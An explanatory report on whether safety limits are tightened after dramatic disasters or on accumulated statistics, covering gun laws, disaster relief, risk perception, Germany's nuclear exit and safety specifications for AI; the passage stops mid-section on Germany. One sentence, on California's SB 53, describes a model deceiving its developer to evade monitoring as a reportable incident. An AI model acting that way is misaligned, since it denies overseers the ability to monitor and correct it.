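# Tightening safety limits after dramatic disasters or on accumulated statistics, and what this means for AI safety specifications

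## What are the two ways in which a safety limit gets tightened?

A safety limit is a binding restriction on a hazardous activity, such as a speed limit, the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water, or the operating conditions in a reactor's licence. Governments usually tighten such limits either because the public demands a response to a disaster, or because somebody analyses years of data on harm and concludes that the old limit was too loose. Developers and lawmakers are now writing safety limits for AI systems, and they have to decide what would justify changing them.

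Suppose a fuel depot explodes one afternoon and kills 100 people, the only such accident in the country in ten years. Over the same ten years, a common model of gas heater leaks carbon monoxide and kills ten people a year, mostly one at a time and in different towns. Each hazard has killed 100 people, but they may not be equally likely to change the rules.

Most people would guess the depot, but the heater deaths are much better evidence of how often the harm occurs. If the deaths are independent and the rate is constant, we can estimate the yearly rate from 100 deaths to within about a fifth, at 95 per cent confidence. One explosion in ten years is compatible with anything from one every two years to one every four centuries. However, the next depot explosion could kill a thousand people in a night, which the heaters almost certainly could not.

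The explosion is a salient event, meaning a single incident that draws wide attention because it is vivid, sudden or frightening, whether it shows a great deal about the underlying risk or almost nothing. The heater deaths become accumulated statistical evidence once somebody compares them with the exposure, which is the amount of activity that produced them. Exposure can be measured in miles driven, operations performed, tasks completed or, here, heaters in use. If deaths stay at ten a year, the risk per heater is constant while a steady million heaters are in use, but it halves if the number of heaters doubles.

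Suppose the country has agreed to accept ten heater deaths a year and wants to know if the risk rises. It could adopt a trigger rule, which fixes in advance what evidence starts a review, a temporary restriction or a change of the limit. For example, a review could start after any calendar year with 15 or more deaths. Chance alone would trigger a review about one year in twelve. Each of these would be a false alarm, meaning that the rule fires although the underlying risk has not risen above the agreed level. If a faulty valve raised the average to 15 deaths a year, the rule would take about two years on average to fire. The exposure and harm that accumulate in that time are the detection delay. Raising the threshold to 20 deaths would reduce false alarms to about one in 290 years, but the rule would then take eight years on average to fire, and the faulty heaters would cause about 40 deaths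 beyond the agreed level in that time.

Better statistics reduce this trade-off but don't remove it. Analysts can use a sequential test, which they update after each new observation, with error rates set in advance. This makes fuller use of the data than a yearly count. Inspectors can also count precursors, which are near misses, test failures or partial failures that could have led to serious harm and happen more often than the harm itself. At the depot, they could count small fuel leaks before anybody died.

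### Both routes in practice

Tightening a limit on the basis of accumulated statistics takes deliberate work, and regulators seem to do it rarely. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, describe a familiar pattern in which a rule fails to prevent "some highly visible calamity" and events force its revision. They contrast this with planned adaptation, in which regulators commit in advance to re-examining a rule from scratch and systematically gather new facts for the re-examination. They collected 32 US federal initiatives that reportedly did something similar, most of them in environment, health and safety, and found that five qualified. They excluded over half at the first check, because they could not confirm that the agency had carried out the plan or because it affected only minor requirements. Some of the rest changed rules without collecting new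 evidence. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its own past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule. The survey was informal and covered only one country, so five in 32 should not be taken as the rate for regulation in general.

Limits on airborne particles are the best developed of the five cases. US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years. The agency has often run late, and some reviews began only after a court order. Even so, the particle standard moved from visible black smoke to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5, as health studies linked illness to the smaller ones. Reviews under the same programme have relaxed some standards and tightened others, whereas revision driven by disasters is unlikely to relax any.

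A dramatic event can also strengthen the statistical route. In 1974 the cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight, and the resulting controversy led Congress to make the National Transportation Safety Board independent of the aviation regulator. The board investigates every civil aviation accident and keeps a database for finding patterns across them.

### Three complaints about disaster-driven revision

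Critics of revision by disaster often run together three complaints that need different evidence.

One problem is that the response can be too large, with the new limit costing more than the reduction in risk is worth. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, blame probability neglect, the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. Their example is the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which a presidential commission expected to cause less than one case of cancer. They argue that the accident ended the construction of new nuclear plants in the United States for 30 years, and that the coal and oil plants built instead surely did more damage to health.

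The example is weaker than it looks, because American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders for several years before the accident. The cancer count is also the wrong test, since a partial meltdown that injures almost nobody can still show that serious accidents are more likely than engineers had thought. To show that a response was too large, one needs to estimate the risk as it stood after the event and the costs and benefits of the measure. These costs and benefits can vary by place. Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite an estimate that the stricter American arsenic limit costs a household 86 cents a year in the largest water districts and $163 in very small ones, so a single national limit could be too strict for a village and too lax for a city.

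People also disagree about what "too large" should measure. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that Sunstein's approach overlooks how risk regulation endorses contested cultural visions. On that view, a public that demands more protection than the expected deaths would warrant may be expressing a value rather than making an error. People might knowingly choose to pay more to prevent 100 deaths in one afternoon than 100 deaths scattered over a decade. This defence seems sound if they would stand by that choice after seeing the numbers, but much weaker if they have never seen them.

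A response can also be the right size but address the wrong hazard. If a faulty level gauge caused the depot explosion, a ban on smoking near the tanks will not prevent another like it. Regulators need evidence of what caused the event and whether the new limit acts on that cause. A measure may even increase another danger. Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest that heavy airport security may lead travellers to drive, which is far more dangerous than flying. They also note that screeners have routinely missed weapons in tests.

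The complaint that disasters crowd out action on quieter harms is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what regulators would otherwise have done, such as whether they would have dealt with the heaters if the depot had never exploded. Some officials told McCray and colleagues that writing new rules already stretched their slim budgets, and a disaster presumably stretches them further. But neglect of quieter harms doesn't by itself show that disasters caused it. Zeckhauser and Sunstein explain that diffuse environmental harms are hard to detect because they take years to appear, raise each person's risk only slightly, and occur while other causes of illness are changing. Regulators might therefore neglect these harms just as badly in a country with no disasters.

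*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a salient event can set off a belief that reinforces itself as it spreads. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, follow what others appear to think, and repeat the accepted view to protect their reputations. Most of the article is about the bad laws that can follow, but Kuran and Sunstein also grant that campaigns built on such events often do good by overcoming public apathy about long-neglected problems.

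### The safety specification in guaranteed-safe AI

Some AI researchers want AI systems to have limits as explicit as those for aircraft or reactors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against both and produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can audit.

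Imagine an AI system that controls a drug pump in a hospital. The world model would be a set of equations for how each dose changes the concentration in a patient's blood, with the uncertainty about patients included. The specification might be that the chance of a toxic concentration stays below one in a million per hour of treatment. Write M for the world model, π for the system's way of choosing doses and ε for the agreed ceiling. The verifier then has to establish that

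P(toxic concentration in an hour | M, π) ≤ ε.

Exposure here is measured in hours of treatment, as it is in miles driven for a car. Choosing ε is not a technical matter, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society settle such criteria by collective deliberation. They also discuss societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents of each size may happen. With such a curve, the parties could state beforehand how much worse they consider one accident with 100 deaths than 100 accidents with one death each.

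This remains an aim for the most advanced systems. Formal verification gives complete certainty under specified assumptions, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), but the methods of mid-2025 could not support strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. The laws and company policies now in force are mostly written in prose. "Safety specification" must therefore be defined broadly enough to include them, as an explicit statement, agreed by the parties concerned, of what an AI system must not do or how much risk it may pose.

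### Why amend it, and why agree on the grounds first

A proof of this kind relies on an accurate world model. If real patients clear the drug more slowly than the equations assume, they are harmed even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose limited periods of deployment and checks during operation that would expose a wrong world model. The right repair after an overdose depends on the cause. If the equations were wrong, the parties need a new world model but can keep the specification. If they never considered a second drug that makes the first one toxic at normal levels, the specification is incomplete and they must amend it.

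Holes of that sort are close to certain with general-purpose AI. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training it (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*), and a supplier may update a model without telling the organisation whose safety argument depends on it. Evaluators often have no agreed correct answer to test against. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends planned review and updating as the default for technologies about which much is still unknown. It recommends separate treatment for extreme risks, where waiting to learn from experience is a poor plan.

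If the parties wait until the need arises to argue over the grounds for amendment, each side will already know which answer suits it. A developer whose product has just caused an accident will find the evidence thin, while a rival or a campaigner will find it overwhelming. They may not even agree that an incident occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in law. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by actual harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 also covers cases where nobody is hurt but a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It is also unsettled whether one model failing in the same way across many deployments counts as one incident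 or many, and any statistical trigger depends on the answer.

The main argument against revising limits is stability. McCray and colleagues suspect that regulated firms would prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and they ask whether it is fair to enforce a rule that the regulator may soon soften. A trigger rule agreed in advance partly addresses this concern, because the parties know what will and will not reopen the limit. Some treaties already work partly this way, including the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances and the whaling convention, which both provide for adaptation to new information. A known date or condition for review also encourages research, since few people will pay for evidence about a decision that everyone regards as closed. A trigger rule cannot list hazards that nobody has yet imagined, so it needs some provision for surprises.

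### How to judge a revision

In this report, a revision counts as too large or badly aimed if the evidence available when the decision-makers acted did not support it, given the size of the possible loss. How the event felt and what happened later do not affect that judgment.

People find this hard to apply. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate a series of medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that kills 8 per cent of patients and otherwise relieves pain and adds years of life. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same things in both cases. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people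 online and found the same bias. Hindsight bias adds to the problem, because people who know what happened overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. A written trigger rule offers some protection, because it records what the parties thought sufficient before they knew the outcome.

Outcomes still count as evidence for the next decision. In Baron and Hershey's illustration, drawing cards from a deck reveals something about its make-up only if that make-up is unknown. The more surprising an outcome is, the more we learn from it. If the country tightens its depot rules and no depot explodes for ten years, that is weak support for the new rules, because at a true rate of one explosion a decade, more than one decade in three would pass without an explosion even under the old rules. But Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident should be judged on what its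 government could know in 2011, whatever happened to gas prices a decade later.

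## Do dramatic events change rules more than the same harm spread out, and why?

Lawmakers and officials pay far more attention to 100 deaths in one afternoon than to 100 deaths scattered over ten years, but the evidence that they then tighten a safety limit is much weaker. American gun law is a good way to study this because each of the 50 states writes its own, mass shootings occur in only a few states in a given year, and ordinary gun murders are a spread-out harm to compare them with.

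### Gun laws after mass shootings

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019; journal version 2020), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 firearm bills that state legislators introduced between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They also listed 169 public mass shootings that each killed at least four people and were unconnected with gangs, drugs or a domestic dispute. According to their later slides on the study, these shootings killed 940 people, while firearms killed 856,897 Americans in total over the same years. The mass shootings therefore caused about one gun death in 900.

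The researchers compared each state's gun bills in the year after a shooting with its bills in other years, then compared that change with the change in states without a shooting. The comparison works only if shootings don't tend to happen where legislators were about to act anyway. Out of 32 economic, demographic and policy variables, only unemployment predicted where shootings would occur, and higher unemployment went with fewer gun bills. When the researchers randomly assigned imaginary shootings to states 1,000 times, they found no effect.

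Legislators introduced 15 per cent more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting. The average state has about 16 such bills a year, so this means two or three extra. Deadlier shootings and those with more television coverage led to larger increases, but the deadliest shootings also got the most coverage, and the study could not separate the two effects.

Luca and colleagues estimate that it would take about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. This estimate is uncertain because it is a ratio with a denominator close to zero. An early draft put it at 66, according to Quartz's *Harvard researchers uncover what happens with US gun laws after mass shootings*. In the model with the most controls, one more mass-shooting death per 100,000 residents adds 1.427 to the logarithm of the expected number of bills, while one more ordinary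 gun homicide per 100,000 adds 0.011, with a standard error of 0.048. A true effect of zero for ordinary homicides would fit the data and make the ratio infinite, while an effect of 0.105 would barely fit and make it 14. It is safer to conclude that legislators responded to mass shootings and showed no detectable response to changes in the ordinary murder rate. The model also removes permanent differences between states, so it cannot be used to test whether states with many murders always have more gun bills.

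Most bills never become law, and the laws passed after mass shootings do not fit well with the idea that disasters tighten limits. Luca and colleagues found no significant rise in laws that tighten gun restrictions. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosen restrictions rose by 115 per cent in the year after a shooting. (The published version gives 120 per cent, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings*.) For example, after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the state's Republican legislature allowed teachers to carry guns in schools.

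These estimates are imprecise. The central estimate for tightening laws is a fall of about 5 per cent, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of a fifth to a rise of a sixth. Each state passes only about one loosening law every four years, so doubling that number adds few laws. Two paralegals classified each law, and the estimates for tightening and loosening use only the roughly half of laws on which they agreed. Tightening laws did increase under both parties after shootings with ten or more deaths, but that finding rests on only 11 cases.

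The pattern makes sense if legislators use a shooting to promote what they already favoured. Poliquin (2021), in *Gun control fails quickly in Congress after each mass shooting*, explains that Democrats tend to blame the environment, including the supply of guns, while Republicans tend to blame the shooter and argue that armed citizens could have intervened. Public opinion splits similarly. Frey and Kirk, in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, used surveys from 1987 to 2018 that happened to be under way when shootings occurred. Support for stricter gun permits rose only among Democrats, except after school shootings, when it rose among Republicans too. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that Republicans, the party that is loosening the law, lose 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties where a shooting occurs.

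Better organisation among supporters of gun rights may explain why Republican legislatures loosened the law anyway. During the study period, these supporters were more likely to write to politicians and give money, and the groups campaigning for gun control had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. That has since changed. UCLA Anderson Review counts 42 state laws that tightened gun rules in 2020 and 14 that loosened them. In June 2022 Congress passed its first major gun-safety law in almost 30 years, a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. These later counts have no comparison group, so they don't show how many of the laws would have passed without a shooting.

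Guns are also an unusual hazard, because two organised camps disagree about whether more of them make people safer. After a fuel depot explosion, by contrast, probably nobody would call for weaker safety rules. The study is therefore strong evidence that legislators spend more time on an issue after a salient event, but it doesn't show much about what they do with that time when everybody agrees on which changes would improve safety. Luca and colleagues also don't conclude that legislators overreact. Where the parties are normally deadlocked, a shooting may simply create an opportunity to pass a change that somebody had wanted for years.

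### Disaster relief and competing news

Mass shootings get more publicity than ordinary murders, but they also differ in their victims, places and motives, and any of these differences might influence a legislator. To isolate the effect of publicity, a researcher needs events that are equally harmful but get different amounts of publicity.

*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examines how news coverage affects American relief for natural disasters abroad, and begins with two storms in India. The first killed 250 people at a quiet time for news. The American networks covered it, the US ambassador declared a disaster two days later, and the victims received American relief. About a year later, in May 1999, another storm killed 278 people on the day a teenager shot six classmates near Atlanta. The networks did not cover the storm, the ambassador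 made no declaration, and the victims received nothing from the US government.

Two storms could be a coincidence, so Eisensee and Strömberg assembled data on 5,212 disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. The Office of U.S. Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19 per cent of them, and the American networks' evening news covered about 10 per cent. Because worse disasters attract both more coverage and more relief, Eisensee and Strömberg looked for things that push disasters out of the news but are unrelated to the victims' needs. They used the dates of the Olympic Games and the number of minutes that news programmes gave to their top three stories in the 40 days after each disaster.

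A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and about 6 points less likely to receive U.S. relief. When the top three news stories took up an extra 2.4 minutes, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. These figures imply that coverage raises the chance of relief by about 70 points for a disaster that is only just newsworthy. The true figure could be a good deal lower, because the standard error is 25 points and the Olympics alone give an impossible estimate of 110 points. Averaged over all disasters, the estimated effect is at most 16 points. The average is smaller because coverage could not have changed the decision in many cases, such as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, when the United States was always going to send help, or many small floods, when it never was.

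The Olympics might distract officials as well as journalists, but the result held when Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the Games that had caused political disputes, such as those of 1980 and 1984. It also held when they left out the busiest third of each year's news and compared only ordinary periods with quiet ones. A quiet news period seems unlikely to lead an ambassador to declare a disaster unless television coverage influences the decision.

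News coverage also favours some kinds of harm over others. By their estimate, a drought must kill 40,000 people to be as likely to get network coverage as a volcanic eruption that kills one. That ratio makes the difference look larger than it is. In their model, ten times as many deaths raises the chance of coverage by about 10 percentage points, so a ratio of 40,000 corresponds to a gap of roughly 46 points between volcanoes and droughts of the same size. Droughts were also among the disasters most likely to receive American relief, so officials evidently learned about them in other ways. Deaths also affect coverage more than other suffering does. Ten times as many people injured, homeless or in need of help raised the chance of relief by about 10 points but the chance of coverage by only 3.

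The pattern also appears outside American television. Fetzer and Garg's *Media Coverage of Disasters* (2025) studied 135 million articles from 123 countries and found that foreign coverage leans towards earthquakes, accidents and wildfires and away from floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Coverage still rises strongly with the number of deaths.

Approving disaster relief is much easier than setting a new safety limit. An ambassador could release the first $25,000 by declaring a disaster. Changing a limit usually takes legislation or a long rulemaking, which gives opponents time to organise after news coverage has faded.

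### When a crisis does change regulation

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for roughly what this report calls a salient event. Under Thomas Birkland's standard definition, given in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the event must be sudden and fairly rare, cause harm, or reveal possible harm, that is concentrated in one place or community, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. An airliner crash meets all these conditions, while the same number of deaths in separate car crashes meets none. This is why aviation has more focusing events than road traffic, even though flying is safer (Birkland, 2019, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*).

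Some focusing events have transformed regulation. In 1989 the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and the spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But DeLeo and colleagues report that single events seldom have this effect. Governments more often act after several similar events, sometimes including events in neighbouring jurisdictions. A run of disasters is also a small body of statistics, so the two routes to a tighter limit overlap. They also overlap when counts of illness climb within months, as in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, because such counts can draw a government's attention much as a sudden disaster would.

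The fullest comparison of cases is *Policy Shock* (2017), a book about oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), rejects the simple view that crises produce regulation. It suggests that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy and America's mass shootings may have produced no significant regulatory change, whereas Congress created the acid rain programme of 1990 without a preceding crisis. It also acknowledges that most of the cases were chosen from those in which some change had followed, so the book can show how crises lead to different reforms, but not how often they lead to any.

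Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists conditions that favour significant reform over cosmetic reform. Significant reform is more likely if the government had already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked, if the harm was severe and had recognisable victims and villains, if crises recur, if there is a persuasive story about the cause, and if people think the same thing could happen to them. That last judgement depends as much on whether their own reactors or oil rigs resemble the one that failed as on how far away it was. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, adds that people judge a crisis against what they are used to, so a safer society may find the same accident more scandalous. If he is right, reducing a risk gives the remaining accidents more political influence.

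Public attention fades quickly after a disaster, but Balleisen notes that working out causes and writing new rules often takes a decade or more. A government that wants to act while people are watching therefore has to use proposals that already exist. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Birkland observes that the political right had wanted many, perhaps most, of its provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks began work more than a year later and reported in 2004. Congress did address the two weaknesses that had let the hijackers succeed, which were checkpoints that missed their weapons and cockpits they could force their way into. But in the same period it also took up a wide range of older ideas about bomb detection, airport staff and criminal law.

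This led Birkland to revise his theory. He had assumed that a focusing event clarifies the cause of a problem and so helps a government learn from it. He now thinks that an event can lead people to propose more explanations. After the shooting at Columbine High School in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, music, parents and school budgets. Congress mostly passed harsher penalties and more money for school security, which it had the constitutional power to do. A new law is therefore poor evidence that anyone has learned from the event, and DeLeo and colleagues warn that many such laws just send more money to existing programmes.

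### Why concentrated harm gets more attention

Psychologists have several explanations, and the experiments behind them are not equally good.

The best-known explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) read out lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the sexes reversed. When asked whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names, because those names were easier to recall. By the same reasoning, people asked about deadly accidents would remember the exploding depot more readily than a gas heater.

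In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) compared people's impressions of how often 41 causes of death occurred in the United States with the statistics. About 80 per cent of respondents thought that accidents killed more people than strokes, although strokes killed nearly twice as many. Respondents also judged tornadoes deadlier than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many people. They generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, and among causes of similar frequency they overestimated the dramatic ones.

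Uncertainty can explain some of this without availability. People who are unsure guess too near the middle, so they overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) found that this account predicted people's answers about as well as one based on recalling deaths among friends and relatives. But guessing towards the middle cannot explain why people rank tornadoes above asthma, which kills more people, so reversals like this are better evidence that vividness matters.

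People also care about features of a hazard other than its death toll. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, summarised surveys in which people rated hazards on many qualities, which fell into two main groups. "Dread" combined fear, lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe. "Unknown" covered how new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science a hazard seemed. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more people wanted strict regulation of it. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of risk experts, whose rankings closely followed annual deaths, put it twentieth. The correlations between these qualities and people's judgements look strong partly because they use ratings averaged over many people. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*,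 objected that the same qualities explain much less of the difference between individuals.

People can dread a disaster without valuing each death in it more than a death that happens alone. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked people in London about this in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*. Most saw no reason to pay more per life to prevent one large accident on the Underground than to prevent the same number of deaths in separate accidents. They would pay about 50% more to prevent a death on the Underground than one on the roads, mainly because passengers have less control there. If this holds more widely, much of the extra response to the depot explosion would seem unjustified to people who calmly compared it with the heaters. Lack of control could justify some of it, though people have little control over a leaking heater either.

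Zeckhauser and Sunstein blame oversized responses on probability neglect. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), the standard demonstration, asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent, roughly in line with the expected loss. For the same chances of a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. Once people pictured the shock, its probability hardly affected what they would pay.

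Another of that paper's experiments did not replicate. In the original, 40 students chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Most took the money when both prizes were certain, and most took the kiss when both had a 1 per cent chance. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with more than 7,000 people and found a tiny difference in the opposite direction. They did not repeat the electric shock experiment, which is closer to the fear of a disaster. Still, probability neglect seems to support claims about public overreaction less well than its prominence suggests.

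In these experiments people judged alone, but the availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein describe also depend on what others say. Kuran and Sunstein argue from cases, such as the buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State. In their account, alarm there went beyond the evidence of illness and helped to produce the 1980 Superfund law on toxic sites. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested a simpler version. They secretly picked either urn A, which held two light balls and one dark, or urn B, which held two dark balls and one light. Students took turns looking at one ball in private, returning it, and announcing which urn they thought it was.

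Suppose that the first two students both draw light balls and guess A. A third student who draws a dark ball should still guess A, because two light balls and one dark ball are twice as likely to come from A as from B:

(2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3) ÷ (1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3) = 2.

Everyone later in the line is in the same position, so they all guess A whatever they draw. Their guesses reveal nothing new, and the whole group may be wrong. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible. This can happen even when no student is frightened or foolish. In a public argument about a hazard, by contrast, someone can collect more data. Cascades should therefore be most dangerous just after a disaster, before anyone has had time to do so.

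### Voters who reward relief

Politicians may respond to disasters because doing so wins votes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared presidential votes in American counties with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster. On average, they did not respond to spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage.

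Federal budgets fit that incentive. Under the main American disaster law, states originally received money to reduce future damage only after a disaster. Between 1988 and mid-1996, the government spent less than 2 per cent as much on this programme as on general disaster relief, according to Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster*. The book also describes Project Impact, a federal scheme from 1997 that helped communities prepare. After an earthquake near Seattle in 2001 did relatively little damage there, supporters gave the scheme much of the credit. The Bush administration cancelled it that year as ineffective, and few local champions fought for it. When a disaster is prevented, there are no victims to photograph, and the people who were saved don't know it.

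The electoral evidence is less settled than this account implies. Berlemann, Eckmann and Eurich (2024), in *Make it Burn*, conclude that studies of whether disaster aid wins votes have not produced consistent results. Voters might also have good reasons to ignore preparedness spending, since they can see a relief cheque but can hardly judge the quality of a flood plan. Politicians face the same incentive whether or not voters have good reasons for ignoring it.

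### Neglect before a disaster and alarm after it

We should probably drop the popular explanation that people care about identifiable victims and are unmoved by statistics. In a well-known experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, people gave an average of $2.38 to a charity after reading about a seven-year-old girl named Rokia, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and found no difference. An earlier meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016), *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, had found only a very small average effect. The explanation also never fit the depot and the heaters well, because a person who dies alone from a faulty heater is at least as identifiable as any one of 100 people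 who die in an explosion.

A more serious challenge comes from experiments in which people give rare disasters too little weight. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered people a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average, at 3.2 points. In the group that read a description of the odds, 64 per cent chose the certain loss. The other group had to learn the odds by pressing two buttons on a screen, as often as they liked, before making their real choice, and only 28 per cent chose the certain loss.

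Most of that second group accepted the risk of a rare, large loss because they had hardly seen it happen. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times per button. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing an outcome that has a 10 per cent chance of occurring on each press. A later meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues (2018) confirmed the gap between choices based on description and those based on experience, and attributed much of it to such small samples.

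The same arithmetic applies to real hazards. Imagine 1,000 towns, each with a fuel depot that has a 1 per cent chance of exploding in any year. After ten years, about 904 towns will have had no explosion, and people there who rely on local experience will think the risk is close to zero. The other 96 or so will have had at least one, which suggests a risk of 10 per cent a year or more, at least ten times the true risk. The average of these estimates across all the towns is correct, but almost every town's own estimate is wrong. A town that relies on its own experience therefore takes too few precautions before an explosion and may take too many afterwards, even if nobody there is frightened or misled by the news.

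News and emotion probably make the swing larger. Before a disaster, most people have only their own uneventful experience to go on. Afterwards, journalists and officials describe in detail what can happen, and people tend to give small probabilities too much weight when they learn of them from a description. The two sets of experiments could therefore both be right, one about people before a disaster and the other about people after it. This explanation is plausible but untested, since laboratory studies rarely follow the same people through a disaster.

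Flood insurance provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2014) tracked insurance policies in American communities hit by large regional floods. The number of policies rose by about 9 per cent after a flood, then returned to its old level over roughly nine years, although the chance of another flood had not fallen. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with flooded ones, the increase was about a third as large. Households can let a policy lapse as the memory fades, but a law passed after a disaster usually stays in force until somebody repeals it. A country can therefore end up with strict rules for the kinds of disaster it has had and weak rules for hazards that have not yet caused one.

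## Was Germany's nuclear phase-out after Fukushima an overreaction?

Germany responded to the Fukushima accident by permanently closing eight reactors. Given what the government could know in 2011, a temporary shutdown for inspections was reasonable, but the permanent closures probably did far more harm than they prevented, because coal plants replaced much of the reactors' output. Critics who call the decision a panic omit that Germany had passed a law to abandon nuclear power nine years earlier and had weakened it only a few months before the accident.

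### Two exit laws and an extension

Germans had protested against reactors since the 1970s, and fallout from Chernobyl in 1986 turned more people against them. In 1998 the Social Democrats and the Greens formed a government under Gerhard Schröder. It negotiated an end to nuclear power with the electricity companies, signed the agreement in June 2001 and put it into law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and limited how much electricity each existing one could still produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. The last reactor would have closed in about 2022.

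Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition, which took office in 2009, postponed the nuclear exit. A law of late 2010 gave older reactors eight more years and newer ones 14, so the last would have run into the 2030s. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Within four days Merkel had suspended the extension for three months, and the authorities had ordered the oldest reactors offline for checks. An estimated 250,000 people joined anti-nuclear protests in the following weeks. On 27 March Merkel's party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for almost six decades, to a coalition led by the Greens.

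A law of August 2011 made the shutdown of the eight reactors permanent, removing 8.4 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, and set closing dates for the other nine. One closed in 2015, one in 2017, one in 2019 and three at the end of 2021. The last three were due to close in 2022, but the government kept them running until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

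The haste had legal consequences. In 2013 a court in Hesse ruled that the order to shut the two Biblis reactors was unlawful. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the electricity companies about €2.4 billion to settle their claims over the 2011 law.

### Estimating a Germany that kept its reactors

The best-known estimate of the phase-out's cost comes from *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019). A simple comparison of the years before and after 2011 would not have worked, because so much else changed. Between 2010 and 2017 renewable capacity more than doubled and coal became cheaper. Output from coal plants stayed roughly level, and Germany's net electricity exports grew from 3.5 to 33.5 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. These figures, which defenders of the phase-out sometimes cite as evidence that coal did not replace nuclear power,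 don't show how much less coal Germany would have burned if it had added the wind and solar plants and kept the reactors as well.

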